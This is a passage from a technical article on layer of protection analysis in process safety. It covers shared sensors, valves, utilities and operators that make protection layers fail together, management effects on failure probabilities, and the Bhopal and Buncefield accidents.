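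The formula may also understate the danger of a coordinated attack. The worksheet treats successful attacks on the control system as an initiating event, with an assumed frequency of 0.01 a year, and correctly gives the control system no credit as a layer against them. But the formula multiplies this frequency by the probability that the control system and the SIS both fail, even though the attack has already compromised the control system. In that case, the probability that the trip is unavailable is about 0.047 at the initial design values. With the 0.001 that the worksheet allows for the remaining layers, such attacks alone would cause about 0.00000047 overflows a year, nearly half the tolerable frequency.

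A company can reduce its reliance on these estimates by adding a layer that no one can reach through a network, such as a mechanical device that stops the inflow at a high level. If this layer had a PFD of 0.1 and worked against every initiating event, it would cut every contribution, including the one from attacks, by a factor of 10. In the last row of the table, the factor required of the trip would fall from about 3,800 to 13.

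## Shared sensors, valves, utilities and people

A LOPA worksheet usually has one line for each protection layer, with a name and a PFD. It may not show which valve a layer closes, what powers the valve or who has to act, so "high-level alarm, 0.1" and "high-level trip, 0.01" can look like separate safeguards even if they share one of these. The analyst checks for this by tracing each layer from end to end and comparing the results.

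### Tracing each layer

The trace starts where the instrument meets the process and follows the signal through the sensor, input card, logic and output card to the final element. It then covers everything these parts need to work, such as electrical power, instrument air (compressed air) and any person who has to read, decide or act. The analyst makes the same list for whatever starts the scenario. HSE's list for a tank's control system includes items that are easy to forget, such as the field equipment that gathers signals and the operators' means of communication with each other.

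Any item that appears on two lists is a possible dependence. The analyst asks whether one failure of that item could disable both layers, or start the scenario and disable a layer. Sometimes the answer is no, as when two shut-off valves share an air supply but both close if the air fails.

The lists have to include the sources behind each supply, because two valves may have separate air compressors that both run from one switchboard. The analyst can stop tracing a supply at the point where its loss would put the layer in its safe state.

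The lists also change with how the plant is running. HSE notes that filling a tank from a ship may involve a different final element and different people than filling it from another tank. An alarm might therefore be separate from the filling control during ship deliveries but share a valve with it during transfers within the site, so each filling route needs its own comparison.

Marszal of Kenexis recommends checking for shared causes either during the LOPA or in a later step called IPL rationalization. There, a smaller group, mostly instrument and control specialists, reviews each credited layer in every scenario that uses it. The group also needs someone who runs the plant, because a wiring diagram does not show which operator answers the alarm at night.

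### One transmitter for control and trip

A company can save money by using the same level transmitter for the control system and the trip. Clause 11.2.10 of the first edition of IEC 61511-1 bars this if a failure of the transmitter would make the control function fail and so place a demand on the trip, unless the company's analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The clause applies to any shared device, and its note lists sensors and valves as the devices that companies often consider sharing.

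The rule exists because one failure both creates the need for the trip and prevents the trip from responding. On the petrol tank, the gauge sticks 0.1 times a year. If the trip reads the same gauge, only the alarm remains. The alarm has its own sensor and a PFD of 0.1, so the tank overfills 0.01 times a year, which is 100 times the study's figure of 0.0001. Improving the trip's logic solver or valve makes no difference. Meeting the company's limit of 0.0001 would require a gauge that sticks no more than once in 1,000 years.

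The analysis has to consider whether the gauge fails by reading too high or too low. A gauge that reads too high stops the transfer early, which is a nuisance but not a danger. A gauge that reads too low, or whose reading stops rising, allows the tank to overfill and also keeps the trip from acting. The standard's note therefore bases the added risk on the shared device's dangerous failure rate, not its total failure rate.

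Clause 11.2.10 is compatible with the note to clause 11.2.4, which permits shared devices if a control failure cannot compromise the safety function. A company may share a device under the note alone if the device's failure would not create a demand, but if it would, the company also needs the analysis in clause 11.2.10. Kenexis says the separation of control and safety systems is often misunderstood.

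A control valve can contribute to a trip without causing this problem. For example, a trip might close both the ordinary inlet valve and a dedicated shut-off valve. If the inlet valve jams open and starts the scenario, the dedicated valve can still stop the flow. The trip's PFD for that scenario must then be based on the dedicated valve alone. The inlet valve counts only as extra protection in other scenarios.

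IEC's guidance is stricter for alarms. An alarm can count as reducing the demand on the trip only if its sensor is neither part of the safety instrumented system nor a control sensor whose failure could create the demand. If the tank relies on filling control, an alarm and a trip, it therefore needs three level sensors, one for each.

### Connections that plug together

Separate transmitters can still fail together if they touch the same fluid. Marszal gives the example of two flow sensors on separate connections that plug at the same time. This problem is hard to spot on a drawing, which shows two instruments, two connections and two cables.

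The effect on the calculation can be large. Suppose a flow control loop fails 0.1 times a year, a fifth of those failures are plugged connections, and in half of those cases the same material has also plugged the connection to the trip's sensor. The trip then cannot detect 0.01 failures a year. The other 0.09 lead to 0.0009 accidents a year, because the trip's PFD is 0.01. The total is about 0.011 accidents a year, 11 times the 0.001 that the study would give.

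The trip's own PFD may be correct when technicians test it with a simulated signal, because the test bypasses the connection. The analyst has to ask the people who clean the pipework how often they find blockages and whether they find them in several places at once. It might be better to measure something other than the flow through the heater's tubes, such as their temperature.

Cold can have the same effect as dirt. Many plants wrap exposed instrument lines in electric or steam heating (trace heating) to keep the contents from freezing or thickening. If one heating circuit serves the lines to the control sensor and the trip sensor, its failure on a cold night can disable both sensors.

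The standard gives the example of a relief valve and a safety sensor that plug with the same material. If a sticky product coats the inside of the vessel, it can block the relief valve's inlet and the sensor's connection together, and the sensor may keep showing the pressure trapped behind the blockage. This shared failure is easy to overlook because the two devices differ in almost every other respect. The relief valve is mechanical and needs no power or signal, while the sensor feeds an electronic trip.

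Suppose that the relief valve and the trip each have a PFD of 0.01, and that the plant cleans both connections every five years. Multiplying the PFDs gives 0.0001. If the plant's product blocks both connections for just the last week before cleaning, the valve and the trip are out of action together for about 0.4 per cent of the time. That is nearly 40 times the multiplied figure, without counting any other cause of failure.

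### Layers that close the same valve

The petrol tank's fault tree showed that a shared inlet valve can dominate the risk even when the alarm and the trip have separate sensors. The shared valve is hard to spot on the worksheet because engineers tend to name a layer after what it detects instead of the valve it closes.

The shared final element may also be a pump. An operator responding to the alarm might press the pump's stop button, while the trip cuts the power to the same pump. Even if both methods of stopping the pump work independently, petrol from a higher tank may continue to flow through the stopped pump under gravity, in which case neither layer prevents the overfill. HSE accepts a pump as the final element of a trip only if the site can show that this flow will not continue at an unacceptable rate, and it expects someone to close an isolation valve afterwards.

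HSE also shows a design in which one valve or pump serves several tanks, and a high level in any of them stops the flow to all. This saves equipment, but if the valve jams, all the tanks lose their trip.

When safety functions with different SILs share hardware, clause 11.2.3 of the first edition requires the hardware to meet the highest of those SILs, unless the company can show that the lower-SIL function cannot impair the higher-SIL one. Kenexis applies this requirement to shared valves on fired heaters. A more reliable valve makes the functions less likely to fail together, but they still depend on the same valve.

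### When the air or power fails

Utilities are harder to trace because they often do not appear on the layer's drawing. IEC's guidance lists the loss of air, cooling water, nitrogen, power, steam and trace heating for analysts to consider as possible causes of a demand on the safety system. The same loss may also disable the protection layers.

Primatech's rule is that a layer gets no credit if it depends on a utility whose loss starts the scenario. This is right for a layer that needs the utility to act, but too strict if "depends" includes equipment that moves to its safe state when the utility fails. For example, in a common type of shut-off valve, air pressure holds the valve open against a spring. If the air fails, the spring closes the valve, as a trip would.

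| Equipment | What happens when the utility fails | Effect on the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve that air holds open and a spring closes | The valve closes | The flow stops |
| Inlet valve that needs air to close | The valve stays open | The loss disables the layer |
| Trip circuit that acts when its current stops | The circuit trips the process | The flow stops |
| Trip circuit that needs current to act | The circuit cannot send its command | The loss disables the layer |
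| Motor-operated valve | The valve stays where it is | The loss disables the layer if the valve is open |
| Alarm and operator's screen | The operator gets no warning | The loss disables the layer |

Clause 11.2.11 of the first edition covers safety equipment that does not go to its safe state when it loses power. The design must detect a break in the circuit or a loss of power, and must include a supplementary supply such as a battery. HSE likewise expects electrically operated valves of this kind to have back-up power and to alert the operator if the main supply fails. For new petrol tanks, its standard design avoids the problem by using a valve that closes on failure.

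Suppose a power cut interrupts a ship's delivery to the petrol tank once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The ship's pumps have their own power and keep running. If the worksheet credits the alarm and the trip as usual, it gives 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.00005 overfills a year. But if the power cut disables the alarm and the trip's valve is motor-operated with no back-up, neither layer works. The tank then overfills 0.05 times a year, 1,000 times the worksheet's figure, unless someone reaches the ship in time. A back-up battery for the valve that fails on one demand in a hundred brings the trip's PFD to about 0.02 in this scenario and the overfill frequency to 0.001 a year. A spring-closing valve shuts when the power fails, which stops the flow.

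A safe state for one hazard may be dangerous for another. A valve that closes when its air supply fails is safe on a petrol tank's inlet, but on the cooling-water line of a hot reactor it could cause an accident. Even on the tank, a sudden closure can send a pressure surge back through the pipework, and HSE warns particularly about the flexible hoses between ship and shore. Fail-safe valves respond only to a loss of air pressure, so this feature doesn't protect against dirty or wet air at normal pressure, which can jam several of them open.

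Relief valves need neither air nor power, but they may share the pipe that carries their discharge to a flare. If a plant loses its cooling water, many vessels can overheat and their relief valves may all open at once. IEC's guidance mentions discharge pipes that are too small for relief from all sources at the same time, and says such cases often need a fault tree. A LOPA can easily miss the problem because it covers one scenario at a time, and in each scenario the pipe seems large enough.

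### The operator as part of the alarm

People also belong on the lists, because an alarm protects nothing unless someone responds to it. Under HSE's test of an alarm's four elements (sensor, annunciator, operator and final element), an extra level switch gets no separate credit in a simple LOPA if the same operator responds by closing the same valve, since the switch only improves an existing layer.

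The operator notices the alarm, diagnoses the problem, plans a response and carries it out. Carrying it out may mean pressing a button, or radioing a colleague to go and turn a valve by hand. In the second case, the list must include the radio and the colleague. If the same radio channel carries instructions for the filling operation, a fault or heavy traffic on that channel can contribute to the overfill and also delay the response to it.

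All four steps have to fit into the time available. In one of HSE's worked examples, a tank 20 metres high receives up to 1,200 cubic metres of liquid an hour. The alarm sounds at 19.72 metres, which gives the operator five minutes to stop the flow before the level reaches the trip at 19.92 metres. The trip then has two minutes before the liquid reaches the top.

Both margins rely on the same flow rate. If a change elsewhere on the pipeline doubled the flow to 2,400 cubic metres an hour, the operator would have two and a half minutes and the trip would have one. If the operator needed five minutes and the trip needed two, the tank would overflow even with every component working. HSE lists changes in filling rate among the possible causes of an overfill, so the initiating event could itself defeat two layers that share no equipment. The analyst needs to compare the assumptions behind each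 setting as well as the hardware.

An alarm can also depend on the initiating event through a person, when whoever made the initial error must also respond to the alarm. HSE's simplest rule gives the alarm no credit in that case. An operator who has miscalculated the space left in a tank believes there is plenty of room and may well dismiss the alarm as false. The alarm is more likely to help an operator who has merely forgotten the transfer, because no such belief stands in the way. A specialist claiming credit for recovery must examine the type of error, how clearly the warning exposes it, and how much time remains.

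Two alarms count as only one layer if the same person answers both. In the tank's fault tree, the operator has a 0.08 probability of failing to respond, and the alarm's sensor and valve together add about 0.02. The site could install a second alarm with its own sensor and valve but the same operator. If an operator who misses one alarm also misses the other, the probability that both alarms fail together is just over 0.08. Multiplying their PFDs of about 0.1 each would give 0.01, which is eight times too low.

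### One worker checking another

Sites often ask a second worker to check a task, but HSE reports that these checks frequently reduce risk less than people expect. Workers can be reluctant to check each other, and a checker may assume that an experienced colleague has done the job properly.

Suppose a worker has to open a valve to send petrol to a particular tank, and opens the wrong one. A colleague comes to check, asks which valve it was, and confirms that it is open. The colleague checked honestly but missed the error, because they relied on the first worker's choice of valve. They would also miss it if both workers used a transfer sheet that named the wrong valve.

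The value of a check also depends on the type of error. If the worker forgets to open the valve, the check may never happen, because many procedures call for it only after the worker reports finishing the task. If the worker opens the valve only partway, the checker will notice only if there is a visible sign that the worker missed. HSE therefore asks the analyst to explain in writing how the checker could succeed where the first worker failed. It describes four levels of dependence, and the table gives examples of each for the choice of valve.

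| Dependence | HSE's description, in brief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | There is no good reason for the checker to notice the error | The first worker points out the valve, and the checker confirms that it is open |
| High | The checker can work out the right action, but has a common link with the first worker or is likely to make the same error | The checker consults the drawing, but already knows which valve a senior colleague chose |
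| Moderate | The checker has a weak link with the first worker, or a moderate chance of making the same error | The checker does not know the colleague's choice, but both rely on the same poor labels |
| Low | The checker is sufficiently independent, and the check is designed to expose the error | The checker traces the pipe from the pump to the tank and records the valve's number before seeing the colleague's record |

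HSE assigns no probabilities to these levels and leaves that to a specialist for each case. Its example of a weekly task with an error probability of 0.01 gives 0.52 errors a year. A checker who misses one error in ten would reduce this to 0.052, and one who misses half would reduce it to 0.26. With complete dependence, it stays at 0.52. People may also take less care when they know that someone will check their work. If that doubled the first worker's error probability to 0.02, a checker who caught half the errors would only bring the rate back to 0.52 a year.

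An analyst can give credit for a check only if a formal procedure requires it and the site keeps records. HSE gives no credit for an operator who looks at the tank from time to time, since that habit can change without review. Workers' checks on their own work are normally part of their basic reliability. A colleague's check may lower the frequency of the initiating event or form part of a protection layer, depending on when it takes place, but the analyst should not count it twice.

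### A dependency table for the tank

The table below shows the comparison for a petrol tank with a separate sensor for each function. The trip has its own logic solver and valve, while the alarm runs through the control system.

| Element | Filling control | Alarm | Trip | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection and sensor | Float gauge on its own roof opening | Level switch on its own roof opening | Radar sensor on its own roof opening | Nothing shared |
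| Cards and logic | Control system, own cards | Control system, own cards | Safety logic solver | Control and alarm share a processor |
| Display | Control-room screen | Same screen | None needed | If the screen freezes, the operator loses both the level and the alarm |
| Person | Filling operator | Same operator | None | No alarm credit if the operator's error starts the scenario |
| Final element | Motor-operated inlet valve | Same valve | Spring-closing valve | No alarm credit if the inlet valve fails |
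| Power | Site supply | Site supply | Site supply | A power cut disables control and alarm, but closes the trip's valve |
| Air | None | None | Site compressor | Loss of air closes the trip's valve |
| Assumptions behind the setting | – | Tank height and filling rate | Same figures | A wrong height or a faster delivery can defeat both layers |

The sensors are fully separate, so an analyst who looked only at them would credit the alarm against every initiating event. Suppose the gauge sticks 0.1 times a year, the operator forgets the transfer 0.05 times a year and the inlet valve fails to close 0.01 times a year. Crediting both layers against all three events gives 0.16 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.00016 overfills a year.

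The table supports crediting the alarm only when the gauge sticks, and only if analysis shows that the shared processor, operator and valve do not undermine it. With that credit, the stuck gauge contributes 0.0001 overfills a year, the forgotten transfer 0.0005 and the failed valve 0.0001. The total is 0.0007 a year, more than four times the first estimate.

The site can use the same figures to decide what to change. A separate valve for the alarm would lower the total only to 0.00061, while assigning the alarm to someone who is not filling the tank would lower it to 0.00025 without a new valve.

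## Organizational causes that weaken several layers at once

The petrol tank's dependency table lists the people who operate each layer but not those who maintain it. On many sites, one team calibrates every level sensor, following one procedure and working within one budget. Layers that share no parts, supplies or operators can still fail together because of something this team does or stops doing.

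A technician may make the same mistake on each layer, bad management may make all the layers less reliable at once, or a manager may decide to take several out of service. In each case, multiplying the layers' PFDs underestimates the probability that they all fail, but the remedy and the size of the error differ.

### One mistake, repeated

Some level instruments calculate the level from the pressure at the bottom of the tank, so the technician has to enter the liquid's density. If the procedure gives too high a density, every instrument set up from it will read low. Using a different model of instrument for the trip does not help, because the error is in the procedure.

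Calculations of a trip's PFD often omit human errors. Bridges and colleagues argue that the standards for safety instrumented systems count only instrument failures, and omit the chance that someone miscalibrates several sensors or forgets to take the trip out of bypass. They say that including these errors can lower a trip from SIL 3 to SIL 1. Suppose a trip's components have a PFD of 0.0005 (SIL 3), but a forgotten bypass disables the trip on 2 per cent of demands. Its real PFD is about 0.02 (SIL 1). If the same crew always bypasses two such trips together and forgets them together, both are unavailable on 2 per cent of demands. Multiplying their corrected PFDs, as if the trips were independent, gives about 0.0004, which is about 50 times too low.

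For layers that rely on people, Bridges and colleagues let each work group, such as an operating shift, appear only once in a scenario. If the operator filling the petrol tank forgets the transfer, the site would therefore get no credit for an alarm assigned to a colleague on the same shift. This rule would be hard to extend to maintenance, because a site with one maintenance department would be left with a single layer in almost every scenario.

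### A well-run plant and a badly run one

Late tests, unfilled maintenance jobs and alarms that operators have learned to ignore each make a layer somewhat more likely to fail, and they tend to occur together.

Suppose a plant is well run 90 per cent of the time, when each layer has a PFD of 0.05. For the other 10 per cent it is badly run, and each layer has a PFD of 0.55. The average PFD is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.1, so each layer looks ordinary in the long-run records. Suppose also that the layers fail independently within each period. The probability that two fail together is

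$$0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.55^2 = 0.0325$$

This is more than three times the 0.01 that LOPA gives. The difference of 0.0225 is the covariance between the two failures, and it arises entirely because the PFD changes between good and bad periods.

| Layers | Product of the average PFDs | Actual probability that all fail | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0325 | 3 times too low |
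| 3 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 17 times too low |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0092 | 92 times too low |

About 93 per cent of the double failures happen in the tenth of the time when the plant is badly run. In those periods, another layer cuts the risk by a factor of less than two, not the ten credited in the study. Multiplying the PFDs would be correct within either period, giving 0.0025 when the plant is well run and 0.3025 when it is badly run. The error comes from averaging the PFDs over both periods before multiplying them.

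The error shrinks quickly as the two conditions get closer together. With PFDs of 0.09 and 0.19, the average is still 0.1, but two layers fail together with probability 0.0109, only 9 per cent above the product. Ordinary variation in maintenance therefore causes little error in a study with two layers, and most of the error comes from rare periods when the layers barely work.

Bad management can also make initiating events more frequent. If an event happens 0.05 times a year when the plant is well run and 0.55 times a year when it is badly run, the average is 0.1 a year. With two layers, the study would predict 0.001 accidents a year, but the true figure is 0.017. Bridges and colleagues do not expect the errors in LOPA's inputs to cancel out, because all the failure rates depend on the same management systems and are therefore likely to drift in the same direction.

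### Several layers out of service

A decision to shut a layer down raises its PFD to 1. Four independent layers, each with a PFD of 0.1, should all fail on one demand in 10,000. But if the site takes all four out of service for six weeks once in ten years, and the hazard remains, all four are unavailable just over 1 per cent of the time, which is more than 100 times the calculated figure. Each outage may have a good reason and the right paperwork, such as a work order for a repair, but the site may not have reviewed the overlap, which creates the danger.

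Such an overlap preceded the accident at Bhopal, India, at a pesticide plant owned by Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. In December 1984, tank 610 at the plant held about 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid. Water got into the tank and started a runaway reaction, which sped up as it produced heat. According to HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a relief valve lifted and a cloud of MIC drifted onto nearby housing. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000.

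Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) summarizes the findings that Union Carbide's investigators reported in March 1985 on the refrigeration, alarm, scrubber and flare. The alarm's set point comes from *Rethinking Bhopal*, published by Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that supports survivors. The details of the spare tank and water curtain come from an article in Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019).

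| Safeguard | Purpose | State on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC at about 0°C, so that any reaction is slow | Off since June, with the tank at about 15 to 20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn operators at 11°C | Disconnected |
| Vent gas scrubber | Neutralize escaping MIC with caustic soda | On standby since 23 October, with manual start only |
| Flare | Burn MIC from the tank or the scrubber | Out of service for maintenance |
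| Spare tank | Take contaminated MIC from another tank | Not empty |
| Water curtain | Spray water on escaping gas | Reached 10 metres, but the scrubber's stack was 30 metres high |

Without refrigeration the tank stayed above the alarm's set point, so a working alarm would have sounded continuously. The plant disconnected the alarm instead of resetting it to a higher temperature. Stopping the refrigeration therefore removed a way to slow the reaction and led to the loss of a warning that it had begun. In its report, as quoted in Bhopal Medical Appeal's *UCC’s Report*, Union Carbide accepts that a colder tank would have "considerably extended the time available for corrective action".

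The operators still had a pressure gauge, but a shift change made it less useful. The tank pressure was 1.1 bar at 10.20 p.m. and had risen to 1.7 bar by 11 p.m., after the change. The new operator, who may not have known the earlier reading, assumed all was well because 1.7 bar was within the normal range.

### Why the safeguards were missing

The plant stopped making MIC on 23 October and put the scrubber on standby the same day. The 1985 article concludes that the plant had disabled its safeguards without recognizing that a hazard remained after production stopped. This convincingly explains the scrubber but not the refrigeration, which the plant had turned off four months earlier. The investigators did not establish when work on the flare began. Bhopal therefore looks more like several decisions whose effects overlapped than a single decision to go without protection.

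The immediate reasons also differ. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) attributes the flare's outage to pipe corrosion and says the plant had moved the refrigeration to another area. Money was probably a background factor. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, the pesticide cost four times as much to make in Bhopal as in the United States, and the company had already decided to close the plant. That makes cost-cutting a plausible motive but does not establish that a budget cut stopped the refrigeration or delayed the flare repair.

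Some safeguards might have failed even in good condition. The supervisor started the scrubber's pumps when the pressure rose. The flow indicator showed no flow, although investigators later thought some caustic soda had flowed. MIC still escaped from the scrubber. The tank probably emptied in about two hours, at roughly 20 tonnes an hour. According to the 2019 article, the scrubber could not have handled such a release even in normal operation. In a LOPA, an undersized scrubber gets no credit, however well the site maintains it. Counting the safeguards out of service therefore overstates how much effective protection the plant had given up.

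The design also made some safeguards depend on one another. Bhopal Medical Appeal (2019) argues in a hazard analysis that the failure of one circulation pump would defeat seven of them. This is clear enough for the cooling system, which worked by circulating the MIC, and for the temperature gauge, which often went off its scale when the pump failed. It is less obvious for the scrubber and the flare, which could run without the pump, although MIC would react faster in a warmer tank and might overwhelm both.

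### Workarounds that became routine

In *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, Bloch and Vaughen (2024) trace the contamination to a series of shortcuts. Union Carbide's design standard called for stainless steel wherever MIC might flow, but the Bhopal plant saved money by using carbon steel for the tanks' vent pipes. Carbon steel rusts in moist air, and rust turns MIC into a solid that clogs pipes and stops valves from closing properly. The designers could accept the cheaper steel because a constant flow of nitrogen kept air out of the pipes.

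The plant later stopped using the pumps that moved MIC out of the tanks, presumably because they were unreliable. Operators pushed the MIC out with nitrogen pressure instead. To build that pressure, they had to close the vent valve, which cut off the nitrogen that protected the pipes. The pipes rusted, solid deposits followed, and workers began washing out the deposits with water, although water in an MIC tank could start a runaway reaction.

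Each workaround solved an immediate production problem but created another, which led to the next workaround. Bloch and Vaughen quote a 1985 report by India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, which found that the staff accepted cleaning with water "as a routine procedure". By the end of November the operators could not pressurize tank 610. Bloch and Vaughen think that deposits had stopped its vent valve from sealing, and that anyone who tried to flush the valve clean would have let water into the tank. This last step is inferred from the condition of the pipes and was not observed.

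### The dispute over sabotage

Investigators agree that water started the reaction at Bhopal, but Loss Prevention Bulletin lists at least four theories of how it got in. The official Indian inquiry, *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985), accepted that the water came through a shared vent line while workers were washing filters more than 100 metres away. The workers had not inserted slip plates, metal sheets that block a pipe during such work. Union Carbide's 1985 report also considered this route, which would have required several valves to be at least partly open.

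The company's other suggestion was that someone had added water through the nitrogen line, by accident or on purpose. A company vice president thought even an accident unlikely, because the water and nitrogen connections had different colours and sizes. The company called a deliberate act possible in March 1985, but its chairman refused to speculate about sabotage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*.

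Union Carbide later made sabotage its defence. In 1988 it released a further study with the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (Kalelkar, 1988). The Indian investigators had already rejected the idea as "obviously an afterthought", according to a press report reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education. The company had an interest in blaming a saboteur, but that does not prove it wrong, and IChemE's database leaves the question open.

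The dispute over Bhopal is about how water entered the tank, which was the initiating event. Union Carbide's own investigation recorded the state of the refrigeration, alarm, scrubber and flare, so the tank already lacked these safeguards even if a saboteur added the water. If routine washing let the water in, the plant's working practices both started the accident and weakened the protection against it, as in the calculation where bad management raises the initiating frequency and the PFDs together. If a saboteur added it, only the missing safeguards had organizational causes.

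### Whether PFDs should reflect management quality

LOPA has no term for the quality of a site's management. The analyst assumes that the site maintains, tests and audits each layer well enough to keep its PFD, and Bridges and colleagues would give no credit to a layer that falls short. This simple rule gives managers a reason to keep up maintenance, but it works only if someone notices when the assumption stops being true. The COMAH Competent Authority reported in *Buncefield*, its account of the causes of the accident at the Buncefield fuel depot, that the management systems for filling tanks were deficient even though independent auditors had checked them.

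A site could instead score its management and multiply every PFD by a factor that depends on the score. This would fit the model of the well-run and badly run plant if the factor described the plant's present condition. A fixed factor for the long-run average would not work, because the factor needed to match the model depends on the number of layers. It is 1.8 for two layers, 2.6 for three and 3.1 for four.

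The main objection is that nobody has the data to set the factor. If the plant in the model were badly run 5 per cent of the time instead of 10, two layers would fail together with probability 0.0175 instead of 0.0325, and few sites could tell which share was right. Bridges and colleagues warn that even 20 years of records may not be enough to establish a control loop's failure rate. They count the discovery of a failed layer as a near miss and think a company should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident with losses, but the industry reports about two. The factor could also count some failures twice, because general failure data may already include failures at badly run sites.

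The objection is weaker for very bad conditions, which a few tests can reveal. A layer with a PFD of 0.55 has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing six independent tests in a row, compared with 74 per cent for a layer with a PFD of 0.05. However, a badly run plant may also have stopped testing.

Bridges and colleagues adjust for management in a cruder way that needs less data. They assign a PFD of 0.1 to relief valves with unaudited block valves, and they set the probability of ignition to 1 at sites without excellent control of changes that affect ignition sources. A site has to use these pessimistic values until its practices justify better ones. This seems more practical than a score because the analyst does not have to convert an opinion about management into a number.

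They also regard any calculated frequency below 0.0001 a year as meaningless, because errors by the people common to all the layers probably outweigh everything else. As evidence, they say that nuclear licensing studies predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years, but they count eight in about 9,000 reactor-years, or five if they include only published cases. The three unpublished cases are hard to check, and the comparison does not show that human error explains the gap, since the studies may have misjudged floods or design faults. The proposed limit would still have large consequences, because the petrol tank's 0.0001 overfills a year is right at the limit, and the one in a million a year that HSE treats as broadly acceptable is 100 times below it.

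A site with poor data can still check how heavily its study relies on good management. Suppose that in a bad period the tank's gauge sticks five times as often, and the alarm and the trip each become five times as likely to fail. The tank then overfills 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.0125, times a year for as long as the period lasts. Three days of these conditions in a year would use up the company's whole allowance of 0.0001 a year, so the manager can see that the trip's specification leaves no room for such periods without a precise estimate of how often they occur.

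## Accidents in which separate layers failed together

Several protection layers may fail in the same accident because they shared something, or because each failed for its own reasons and stayed broken until the others failed too. Investigators can often tell which happened by asking whether repairing one layer would have restored another. If so, the plant needs to separate the layers. If not, separation would have made no difference, and the plant needs to find broken equipment sooner.

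At Bhopal, most of the safeguards were out of service for separate reasons. The accidents at Buncefield, Texas City and Toledo combined both kinds of failure. In all three, flammable liquid overfilled a vessel before control room operators understood what was happening.

### Buncefield, 2005

Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot could hold 6 million litres of petrol. On the evening of 10 December 2005, it began to fill from a pipeline. An automatic gauge measured the level and sent it to a screen in the control room. Three alarms, called "user", "high" and "high-high", relied on the same reading. A separate high-level switch, set above them, was meant to sound its own alarm and shut the valves on the incoming pipelines.

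The COMAH Competent Authority, the joint safety and environmental regulator for such sites, found that the switch was already out of action. The gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m., so the displayed level stopped rising and its three alarms could not sound. Two and a half hours later, petrol began to pour from the vents in the tank's roof and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. At 6.01 a.m. someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably ignited by a spark from the pump. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one.

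| Apparent layer | What it needed | State on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor watching the level | The gauge and one display screen | The reading had frozen, in a window at or near the back of a stack |
| User, high and high-high alarms | The same gauge | None could sound |
| Stop button on the screen | A connection to the tank valves | Nobody had ever installed one |
| Final alarm and pipeline shutdown | The high-level switch | The switch could not operate |

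#### The gauge and its alarms

All three alarms relied on the same gauge, so freeing it would have restored them all. They failed the test of complete independence because the failure of that gauge also started the scenario.

The alarms would have warranted little credit even with a working gauge. The depot's eight supervisors relied on them to control filling, and each used them differently. Some let the level pass the high alarm and occasionally the high-high alarm. An alarm that normally prompts the supervisor to end a delivery is part of the filling control, so it cannot also count as a protection layer against a failure of that control.

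Brazier (2025), in *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control*, attributes the missing high-level alarm to the switch and does not mention the alarms on the gauge. The tank had both kinds, and they failed for different reasons. Brazier also notes that the supervisors were confused after the shift handover and did not realize that Tank 912 was filling. They were therefore not looking at its level, so an accurate reading might not have helped without an alarm.

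#### The switch and its padlock

The high-level switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank and set off the alarm, and returning it to the horizontal put the switch back into service. The lever could also be lowered to a position meant for tanks where the same model detects a low level, but on Tank 912 that position disabled the switch.

A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain this to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in or fall to the lower position after a periodic test, which disabled the switch. A technician could therefore test the switch successfully and leave it disabled, so even a perfect test record would not have shown that the switch still worked after the tests.

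The gauge and the switch had separate faults and separate sensors, and an analyst who compared their components would have found them independent. But Motherwell also maintained the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes cleared the fault by raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called Motherwell, which never properly identified the cause. The site's electronic defect log did not show the 14 failures, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

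The contractor, Motherwell, was a possible common cause, but the two faults were different, and TAV's poor instructions might have misled a more careful installer too. Motherwell's role better explains why both faults lasted than why they arose. The site's owners also contributed. They had no formal contract setting out what safety-critical work required, and they replaced the switch in 2004 without a management-of-change review, which might have prompted them to ask how to test the new model.

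#### What a LOPA would have credited

Tank 912 had the same arrangement as the petrol tank whose alarm relies on the stuck gauge. The table starts with the usual values for that tank and corrects them one at a time. The gauge failed 14 times in 102 days, a rate of about 50 a year.

| Calculation | Gauge failures a year | PFD of gauge alarms | PFD of switch | Overfills a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
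| Credit for both layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| No credit for alarms on the stuck gauge | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Actual rate of sticking | 50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Switch out of action | 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 |

The last figure is too high, since the tank did not overfill every week. The gauge must often have stuck when the tank was not close to full, or supervisors must have noticed in time. Even if a stuck gauge would have caused an overfill only one time in 50 without protection, neglect would still have made an overfill 1,000 times more likely than the second row implies, whereas the shared gauge accounts for a factor of 10.

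A correct LOPA would have removed the credit for the alarms and shown the need for a more reliable trip. But a better switch with the same lever and no padlock would have failed in the same way.

If the switch was always out of action, multiplying by a PFD of 1 gives the right answer, so the mistake would be in the PFD, not the multiplication.

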